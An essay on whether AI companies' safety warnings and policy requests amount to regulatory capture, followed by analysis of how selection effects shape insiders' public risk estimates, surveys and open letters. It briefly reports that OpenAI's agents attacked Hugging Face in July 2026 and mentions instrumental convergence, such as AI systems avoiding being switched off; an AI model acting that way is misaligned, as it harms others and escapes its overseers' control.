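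Suppose a law makes every AI developer pay $20 million a year for safety audits. That is 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year, but 20% for a startup that takes in $100 million, which could easily be more than the startup's profit. The startup raises its prices, and $50 million of its business moves to the large company, which spends $20 million serving the new customers. The large company gains $30 million from them and pays $20 million for its audits, so the law leaves it $10 million a year better off.

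If the law instead exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the startup pays nothing and keeps its customers, while the large company is $20 million worse off. Some of the moat remains, because a startup whose revenue reaches $500 million would then owe 4% of it, 80 times the large company's share. But the exemption removes most of the large company's reason to use the law against startups. The exemptions in a proposed rule are therefore the first thing to check when judging whether it is a moat.

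Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described the politics of regulation in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the bans closed the legal shops. A politician could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists' reasons.

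A bootlegger's support for the ban doesn't show that the Baptists are insincere, or that alcohol is harmless. In AI, one person can play both parts. Amodei may be sincerely afraid of what AI will do and also run a company that would profit from the rules he wants.

### Sacks, Clark and the interests of the accusers

The best-known version of the charge came in October 2025, after Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work, published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), an essay about his fear of where AI was heading. He wrote in a preamble that signs of situational awareness in AI systems pointed to something complex inside them that nobody could fully explain or predict. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture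 happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself at the public's expense. Sacks also said Anthropic was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups, according to *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025).

Clark called the attack perplexing. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his reply that Anthropic had supported SB 53, a California transparency law, only because Congress hadn't produced a national standard. He also said that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit everyone in the industry. Amodei published a rebuttal a week later, and the investor Reid Hoffman took Anthropic's side (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Clark's point about thresholds is the useful part of his reply because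 anyone can check it against the text of a law without deciding whether he is sincere.

The people who make the charge have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist as well as a government adviser (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, has made similar arguments for years. In *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), the firm warned that without startups "large, deep-pocketed incumbents will control the market". China's state-run newspaper *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

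These interests are a reason to check the accusation, just as Anthropic's interests are a reason to check its warnings. The two sides also agree more than Sacks's language suggests. Andreessen Horowitz itself asks for a national transparency standard for AI models and for protection against catastrophic cyberattacks in its roadmap.

### Whom the proposed laws would bind

If AI companies mainly wanted to shut out competitors, they would ask for licences or other burdens that reach small developers and developers of open models, which anyone can download and run. They would resist rules that bind only themselves. They would also lobby in private for the rules they request in public, because the rules can't hold back competitors until they become law. A company that only wants to look responsible can benefit from requesting a law in public while hoping it fails.

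Altman gave the first of these predictions some support in May 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Licensing is a classic barrier to entry, but he proposed it only for models above a threshold and said new rules shouldn't stop the work of smaller companies, researchers and open-source developers.

Later requests have mostly kept the threshold but dropped the word "licence". In September 2026, OpenAI called for national rules that would apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or small developers. It added that frontier safety policy should not become a disguised policy on open models. The state laws that Anthropic and OpenAI support are structured similarly.

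| Law or proposal | Who has to comply | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Supported before it passed | Said afterwards that it could live with the law, and now supports it |
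| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Supported | Supports |
| National rules (proposed in 2026) | Developers of the most capable models | Asked for mandatory testing in June | Asked for mandatory rules in September |

A startup with $100 million in revenue would avoid the main burdens of every law in the table unless it spent an extraordinary amount on training, so these laws are poor evidence of a plan to shut out startups.

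*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, also found little worry among experts that companies would use AI policy against competitors. The researchers interviewed 17 AI policy specialists in early 2024 and approached nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed the use of policy against competitors. One of the three thought developers weren't yet trying to shut out competitors because they hadn't turned their technology into a successful business. That reason no longer holds, now that Anthropic takes in billions of dollars a month.

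Another interviewee, an economist at a think tank, gave a reason that has held up better over time. The economist said that regulatory barriers to entry don't really apply to an industry where a single training run costs a billion dollars. The price of computing already keeps nearly everyone out, and a newcomer who can find $1 billion for training can probably find another $20 million, or 2% more, for audits.

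A rule can also restrict entry without charging a small company anything directly. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require only "very large" developers to hire licensed organisations to assess them continuously. According to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in the political commentator's newsletter Amuse on X, a developer would count as very large if it had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years. The commentator worries that there will be too few assessors, so that a new lab could run out of money while it waits. That is a sensible worry about licensing schemes in general, but under the thresholds he gives, the companies waiting would be among the richest in the industry. Smaller "large developers" would instead need an annual audit, and a shortage of auditors could hurt them.

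### Where the charge fits better

Open models at the frontier are a harder case for Anthropic. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that a qualified third party test every model above a threshold of computing power, and that the government be able to block any model that fails. He compares this to how the US Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. He also wants developers of advanced models to protect their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from theft.

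Anthropic keeps its weights secret, so it would have to protect them anyway. A company that releases an open model publishes the weights for anyone to copy. Taken literally, a duty to protect weights would forbid that company's whole way of doing business once its models crossed the threshold. Amodei also thinks regulators should be able to reverse a release, but nobody can recall an open model from the thousands of computers that have downloaded it.

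The rule could still be right. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, publishing it would be more dangerous because nobody could undo the release. But a legislator should notice that Amodei's proposal would burden Anthropic's open competitors much more than it would burden Anthropic, and ask him how an open developer could comply.

Amodei's requests about China fit the charge most closely. He wants the United States to tighten its controls on exports of advanced chips, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to compete without affecting Anthropic's own supply. But someone who feared that an authoritarian government would get powerful AI first would ask for the same controls. A listener therefore can't tell from the request which motive is stronger, and Congress would have to judge the controls on their effects.

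The number of different laws also matters, because lawyers are partly a fixed cost. Complying with 50 state laws would burden a small company more than a large one, so a large company that wanted to shut out competitors might welcome them. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* reports that in June 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, he still opposes a broad federal override of state laws. But Amodei combined his objection to the ban with a request for a national transparency standard, and Clark has said that one federal standard would be better than many state ones. It is hard to see why a company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask Congress to remove a barrier to them.

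### Rules that bind only the companies themselves

Any company might oppose a rule that would bind only itself and a few rivals, so opposition reveals little. Support for such a rule is more informative and counts against the charge. Anthropic was the only major AI company that publicly backed SB 53 before California adopted it.

This support required little new spending from Anthropic, however. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, and Anthropic had been publishing such a plan since 2023. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law because they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. This is the Salop and Scheffman mechanism again, but here the rivals whose costs rise are other large companies that had done less about safety. If the practice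 is worth having, the public gains from their extra spending, and legislators can accept Anthropic's advantage as a side effect.

Another reason OpenAI gave up little by supporting two California bills on auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, is that they have little effect on it for now. They also have little effect on startups. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* reports that the governor signed both on 9 September 2026, the day OpenAI announced its support. SB 813 creates criteria for choosing organisations that can evaluate AI systems, but it doesn't by itself make any developer hire one, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) explains. AB 1405 requires California to have a register of auditors ready by 2029.

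The national rules would burden the companies more. Amodei's June proposal would let the government stop Anthropic from selling a model it had spent billions on. OpenAI's September request includes evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). A company that only wanted to keep out small rivals would hardly need to give the government a veto over its own main product. But a proposal doesn't bind the companies until it is enacted, and both knew that Congress had yet to pass any national framework. A better test will be what their lobbyists say about the details when a bill is close to passing.

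### What they asked for in private

OpenAI has a poor record on this test. In 2022, while European officials were negotiating the AI Act, it told them that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system and so shouldn't carry the duties the Act would place on such systems. *TIME* revealed this in June 2023, a month after Altman had asked the Senate for licensing. Tech Policy Press argues that OpenAI worked to weaken parts of the Act that would have increased oversight of AI companies.

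California's SB 1047 was close to what Altman had proposed. It called for safety plans, outside audits and incident reports. OpenAI opposed the bill, saying that the federal government should set such rules, and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom for a veto after the legislature passed it. Newsom vetoed it, objecting among other things that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, a limit that spared startups.

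The bill would also have created a public computing cluster for researchers and startups that couldn't afford their own. A company that wanted to keep out competitors would have had a reason to oppose the cluster, but it would have liked a law with costly duties and no exemptions. OpenAI showed no sign of asking for such a law. In 2024 it seems to have wanted less regulation, regardless of who had to comply.

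Wei and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with many companies that support AI regulation in public being much less supportive in private. They cite other researchers' figures showing that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023.

Kayser-Bril makes a rival accusation, that talk of extinction helped companies weaken regulation. He points out that in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and a few seconds later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Within months, he adds, she was pushing to water down the AI Act. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* that companies' influence over regulation threatens the rule of law.

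OpenAI's private lobbying fits the theory that AI companies use warnings to get weak rules better than the theory that they use them to get tough rules that keep out competitors. A company could conceivably use the same warning to do both, seeking tough rules in Washington and weak ones in Brussels. But a critic who holds both theories can explain any law, strict or weak.

The companies' message has also changed with the government. After Trump returned to office, they shifted from asking for regulation and warning of dangers to talking about growth and beating China, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025). Eighteen months later, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called for mandatory rules. OpenAI said it had reconsidered some bills because AI's capabilities had recently jumped. But political pressure may also have contributed, since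 OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 and such incidents had prompted calls for tighter regulation.

Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state laws on AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million promised by backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. It has campaigned against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law for frontier developers. OpenAI now lists the RAISE Act among the laws it supports. Brockman gave as an individual, but a listener may still wonder whether his donation or the company's endorsement better represents what OpenAI's leaders want.

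Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour safeguards on AI. The donation is consistent with Anthropic's public requests, so the company passes the test that OpenAI fails. But a sincere company and one trying to shut out competitors would both act consistently, so the donation rules out only the suspicion that Anthropic secretly doesn't want the laws it asks for.

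### Pacing as a policy request

Amodei's call for a slower pace needs separate treatment because any benefit to Anthropic wouldn't come from compliance costs. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside each frontier company with employee-like access. It then calls for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and for governments to seek similar limits worldwide, including with China.

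Antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, so the second step needs the government's help. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* describes this step as a way for large companies to stop competing. AI developers spend enormous sums on the next model partly because their rivals do. If they all slow down together, each can sell its current model for longer and spend less on replacing it.

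Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race. Slowing every developer equally tends to preserve their order, which benefits the leader. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Karpf is still willing to accept that Amodei's concern is genuine, and the details of the plan fit that reading too. If each company would slow down only if its rivals did, they need an agreement, and an agreement to prevent a catastrophe would look much like one to protect profits. The two would differ in who sets the limit and what lifts it. An agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe might have a regulator let each company proceed once its model passes a safety test, rather than have five chief executives choose a date.

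Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out a more detailed plan, a law with five elements, including speed limits on AI that improves itself. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes one possible version, in which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. The government could also block models it judged unsafe. Such a law is better than an agreement among companies because officials would hold the power and the public could see the rule.

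Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A cartel member wouldn't normally slow down before the others had agreed to, since rivals can use the time to catch up. But six weeks is short, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of why it delayed.

The choice of evaluators needs more scrutiny than the delay. The American Conservative says that METR, the AI-testing nonprofit Amodei gives as an example, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy. A co-founder of that foundation works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, who is Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The same article says Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

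That contract costs $200 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. If a law made every frontier developer buy something similar, a company with $1 billion in revenue would have to spend 20% of it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Congress could follow that model by having the government appoint the evaluators and charge each company in proportion to its size. That would remove most of the barrier to smaller competitors and most of the worry about family ties.

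### What the charge can discredit

The accusation is strongest against the remedies insiders propose. Policy advice is already the weakest kind of claim an insider makes, and a company's interest in a particular rule is a further reason to examine its draft before adopting it. But a rule can be good even if a company profits from it. Sunday closing laws may have reduced drunkenness while enriching bootleggers, and a voter who cared about drunkenness would have needed to check whether it fell.

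A legislator who suspects Anthropic's motives can amend its proposal. She can keep the tests but raise the threshold at which they apply, and let officials choose the evaluators. She can also ask open developers how the rule would affect them. If Anthropic then stopped supporting the law, that would be some evidence that it wanted to shut out competitors.

She would have learned much less about the danger. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning a superintelligence is no less likely to be true because Amodei's preferred rule would hurt open models. If she became convinced that Anthropic warned only to get its rule, she should stop counting the company's warnings as evidence, but she would still have the incidents, the test results and the warnings of people with nothing to gain from the rule.

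Academics, politicians and philanthropists joined AI executives in signing the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of these signatories don't share technology executives' possible self-interest. David Krueger, an AI researcher who says he has been in the field for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, told Canadian members of parliament that the concerns go back decades (openparliament.ca). He allowed that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, but called it "demonstrably false" that the idea of extinction was a corporate stunt.

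Some of the people who are most afraid of AI also reject the companies' remedy. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, answered Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill with Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Anthropic has said for years that it wants to build powerful AI safely. Casar's bill would forbid the product that Anthropic's investors are paying for, so nobody can dismiss it as a way to protect the company from competitors.

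## Correcting for who becomes an insider and who speaks out

Hubinger, Marks and Coxon aren't a random sample of the people who understand AI. Each chose to join a frontier company, stayed for a while and then decided to post about the danger. If worried people are more likely than others to do these things, the public hears more worry than experts as a whole feel, and if they are less likely to, it hears less. This selection effect can mislead listeners even when every speaker is honest and careful and has no money at stake.

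### The same knowledge, two different averages

Suppose 1,000 researchers know the same things about AI but judge them differently. 500 of them put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 300 at 5% and 200 at 20%, which averages 6%. A frontier company then recruits from this group. The table shows who joins if worry draws people in, and who joins if the most worried mostly stay away.

| Estimate | Researchers | Join if worry draws people in | Join if the most worried stay away |
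|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 50 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| 5% | 300 | 90 (30%) | 90 (30%) |
| 20% | 200 | 100 (50%) | 20 (10%) |
| Average estimate | 6% | 10.4% | 5.6% |

A senator who heard that insiders put the risk at 10.4% and outsiders at less than 5% could easily conclude that the insiders had seen something frightening, even though nobody in this example learns anything by joining.

The choice to speak publicly can distort the average again. Suppose 30% of the most worried speak out, and 10% of everyone else, among the 240 people who join when worry draws them in. The average estimate the public hears is then 14.8%. If the most worried instead fear for their jobs, so that only 10% of them speak out while 30% of the calmest do, the average is 7.6%.

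If the senator knew the joining rates, she could undo the first distortion by dividing the number of insiders in each group by the share of that group that joined. The 50 people who say 1% would become 500 again, the other groups would also return to their original sizes, and the average would return to 6%. Nobody knows the rates for a real company, but she can still ask what makes people more or less likely to join and how strong those effects might be.

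### Who joins

Someone who thinks AI is mostly hype has little reason to work for a company that is trying to build superintelligence. Such people usually think extinction is unlikely, so their absence raises the average estimate of extinction risk inside these companies. Anthropic also attracts people who want to work on safety, which raises the average there further.

Other factors lower insiders' average estimate of the risk. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 50% may refuse to help build the technology. The companies also appeal to people excited by what AI could do, and they pay enough to attract people who have never thought much about the danger.

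*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) gives an idea of how strong self-selection can be. In March 2026, about 180 people came to a Harvard book event where Nate Soares argued that sufficiently advanced AI threatens everyone with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, the audience estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% band. When AI researchers answered a nearly identical question in 2023, their median was 5%.

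Inside knowledge can't explain why the audience was ten times as worried, since most of them knew far less about AI than the researchers did. Part of the gap comes from the question, because Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". They also offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and the two surveys were separated by more than two years of AI progress.

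A second question allows a cleaner comparison because other pollsters had used the same wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023. The dates still differ, and only four of the 89 were undergraduates, but the wording can't explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from who chose to attend a talk about extinction.

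Choosing a career at an AI company is a bigger commitment than attending a talk, so its selection effect could be just as large and could go in either direction. Kestin and Soares suggest that career choice may have lowered the researchers' 5% estimate, because people who expect AI to be very dangerous may avoid the field.

### Do people worry because they know more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, which asked how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research and what they thought of the risk. One idea was instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more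 capable than their supervisors.

Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those least familiar with AI safety ideas were also the least concerned. For example, 41% of those who didn't know much about scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn an AI system off if it behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well.

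One reading is that learning the arguments makes people worry. Field leans towards this, suggesting that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, a listener should give more weight to safety researchers such as Hubinger and less to a machine-learning professor who has never looked into the subject.

Alternatively, people who are already worried may go and learn the vocabulary. Believers in astrology know more astrological terms than sceptics do, but that doesn't make astrology true. The sample included at most about ten safety researchers, most of whom had been through a single fellowship in Cambridge that also funded the survey. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and he acknowledges that those already interested in safety may have been keener to reply.

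Field's survey included an experiment in which each participant read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but too little for him to conclude that the texts had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for scepticism, the warnings should have raised concern more, although a few pages can convey only a little of a large literature.

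At the Harvard event, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher probability afterwards, and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. So about an hour of argument can raise a newcomer's estimate, at least when the main speaker is an advocate and most of the room already agrees with him. The study had no comparison group that heard a sceptic, and Soares was both the speaker and one of its authors.

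Both readings are probably partly true, and the link is fairly weak. Field found a correlation of 0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated, so knowledge of that idea accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine-learning concepts, so each camp can point to a gap in the other's knowledge.

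The differences between jobs are more useful for judging the September warnings. On a five-point scale, where 5 meant strong agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, the safety researchers in Field's sample averaged 1.6 and the industry engineers and researchers averaged 3.6. Hubinger and Marks are both safety researchers. So is Joe Benton, another Anthropic employee, who according to Lichtenberg called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Their agreement is much better evidence of what Anthropic's safety teams think than of what its engineers or salespeople think.

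### Who stays and who rises

Worry can drive people out of a company. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who jointly led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". When worried people leave, the average estimate of the risk among those who remain falls, even though nobody has been reassured. Those who stay also have a motive to worry less, because it is unpleasant to spend every day on work you believe may kill your children.

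Other forces keep worried people inside AI companies. Someone who thinks superintelligence is coming regardless may feel a duty to stay and make it safer. Managers who take the danger seriously may promote people who agree with them, and a sceptic may get tired of colleagues talking about catastrophe and leave.

Many people who leave one frontier company join another, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic. The investment firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way round (Fortune, 2025). It also found that Anthropic had kept 80% of the staff it hired in the previous two years, Google DeepMind 78% and OpenAI 67%. The figures don't show why people moved, and many may have wanted better pay or a better product. But if some moved because of safety concerns, OpenAI's staff became less worried on average and Anthropic's more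 worried, without anyone changing their mind. A poll at either company alone would then be a poor guide to what insiders in general believe.

The New Republic quotes Marks as saying that more senior employees tend to be more worried. That is a serious warning if they worry more because they have seen more evidence, but there are at least two other explanations.

Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company. Amodei's concern dates back to at least 2013, so it can't have originated in anything he saw at Anthropic. Early employees joined a small organisation where people talked about little else, while later ones joined one of the most valuable companies in the world. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*,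 so at least 82% of the staff had been there for less than two years. If early recruits were more worried and now hold most of the senior jobs, that would produce the pattern Marks describes.

The second is promotion. A company run by worried people may advance those who share their worry, whether or not the worry is justified.

These explanations predict different patterns, so someone with access to the staff could test them. If evidence causes the concern, people's estimates should rise after they move into jobs where they see more of it, and this should happen at every company. If the choice of whom to promote causes it, those promoted should already have been more worried than their peers, and senior staff should be calmer than junior staff at a company with relaxed leaders. If the date of joining causes it, an engineer who arrived in 2021 and was never promoted should be about as worried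 as a director who arrived the same year.

Meta offers a little evidence, because its chief executive has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover. Yann LeCun led AI research there for years and was never alarmed. But Shengjia Zhao, now chief scientist of Meta's AI lab, warned in July 2026 of "unprecedented social and safety risks". Two people are too few to settle the matter. Marks works at Anthropic and offered no data, so his remark is a reasonable observation about Anthropic but a guess about other companies.

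### Who speaks in public

Insiders who are alarmed have a reason to speak out. A researcher who leaves an AI company thinking that everything is fine will probably announce a new job and praise former colleagues, and journalists don't write about such announcements. This pushes up the risk estimates that the public hears.

Contracts can discourage insiders from speaking out. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Staff who refused could lose shares that had already vested, and those who signed couldn't disclose that the agreement existed. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, though he believed it would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story came out, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested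 shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. Two months later Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements had contained similar clauses, and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

Until then, outsiders could have taken the silence of former OpenAI staff as a sign that the staff had nothing to complain about. The agreement was secret, so outsiders didn't know to ignore the silence.

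The Hill reported that six of the people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter in June 2024 stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signers wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address those concerns. According to Engadget, they asked for protection from retaliation, an anonymous way to alert regulators and the public, a culture of open criticism, and an end to agreements that forbid criticism.

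Even without such a contract, staff have a lot to lose. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting what holders would pay to exercise them, and about half had vested, according to IBTimes UK's report on the company's prospectus. That averages more than $18 million per current employee, though some holders have left and the prospectus doesn't show how the options are distributed. Staff could sell 10% on the first day of trading, but eligible holders have to wait for Anthropic's 2026 results to sell another 35%, so most of this wealth still depended on the share price at the end of the year. At OpenAI's British arm, staff cost an average of £2.3 million each in 2025, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026).

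A general warning about superintelligence puts those shares at much less risk than a report that a particular safety test was badly run. The public therefore probably hears too many forecasts and too few reports of what insiders have seen.

### What whistleblower law covers

By late 2026 several laws protected insiders who reported some of these observations. The main American one, California's SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. It also bars contracts that would prevent such reports. The largest developers must give staff an anonymous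 internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on what the company is doing about the report.

SB 53's whistleblower protection has two large gaps. First, it covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers every employee, but it protects only reports of lawbreaking, and a company can do something very dangerous without breaking a law. Second, SB 53 protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, so it doesn't protect someone who posts the same facts on X.

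European law goes further. From 2 August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive was due to cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive can protect even a public disclosure if the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. But most frontier researchers work in California or London. British law protects workers who disclose a likely danger to health or safety, but sets stricter conditions for going to the press than to a regulator.

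Anthropic's share listing in November added another protection. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public company can't retaliate against employees for telling regulators, Congress or a supervisor about what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. An Anthropic researcher who knew that the prospectus misdescribed the company's test results would probably be covered, but one who only thought the company was being reckless would not be.

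These laws let staff bring a regulator specific concerns that would be dangerous to publish, so a regulator, unlike a journalist, may hear from people who would never speak publicly. If staff know about this channel and trust it, a lack of reports to an attorney general is slightly stronger evidence that they have no such concerns than a lack of public posts.

### How many insiders agree with the "Pacing the Frontier" letter?

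*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter that Marks attached to his post, has the largest collection of insiders' names. The letter calls for tools to pace automated AI development. A copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) posted under the same title on the day the letter came out has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Willison reports that there were 1,324 by early August.

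The level of agreement that more than a thousand signatures represent depends on how many people could have signed. The researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, and the blogger thezvi reproduces his figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The lowest possible level of agreement assumes that everyone who didn't sign disagreed, and the highest assumes that they all agreed but never saw the letter, were too busy or preferred not to sign.

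| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Lowest share who agree | Highest share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% | 100% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% | 100% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% | 100% |

The LinkedIn counts are rough. OpenAI had only 4,500 staff in March and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026* in The Indian Express. With 4,500 staff, its lowest possible share would be 7.8%. Google's could be lower than the table shows, because its signers include people from outside DeepMind. Even with the smaller workforce figures and all 1,324 signatures, the lowest possible share for the three companies together is only about 7%. The highest possible share stays at 100%, because the organisers collected signatures but not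 refusals.

The letter therefore can't show whether most insiders agree with it. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed, so agreement is more than a fringe view among the leaders. Thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, and adds that far more than 4% of the biggest names signed. That higher share fits Marks's remark about seniority, but could just as easily reflect whom the organisers asked.

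Signing the letter also didn't commit anyone to much. The signers write that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and they don't mention extinction. Thezvi praises this as a way to get signatures from people who disagree about how bad things are. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world was locked in a deadly race, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, says in Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they don't want a pause. Many signers may share the fear of extinction that Marks described when he attached the letter, but their signatures aren't evidence of it. Some signers also have no special knowledge of the risk, such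 as a recruiter and an account executive at Anthropic.

Employers' attitudes mattered too. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic publicly supported the letter on the day it appeared, so an Anthropic employee who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

In October 2025, an earlier petition called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) counted six current Anthropic employees among the signers, four from OpenAI and five from Google DeepMind, but no leaders of the three companies. Those 15 signers compare with 1,095 for the July petition nine months later. Some of the increase may reflect growing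 fear, especially after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the July petition's request was much milder, and company leaders had signed it. Anyone who used the number of signatures to estimate insiders' fear would have greatly underestimated it in October, greatly overestimated it in July, or both.

### A better way to ask

An anonymous survey of every employee would remove most of the distortion caused by who speaks in public. An independent organisation should run it, because staff may not trust their employer to keep answers secret. The survey should ask each person for the probability of a defined outcome by a defined date, and for their job, seniority and year of joining, in bands broad enough that nobody can identify a colleague. The answers would also let researchers test Marks's claim.

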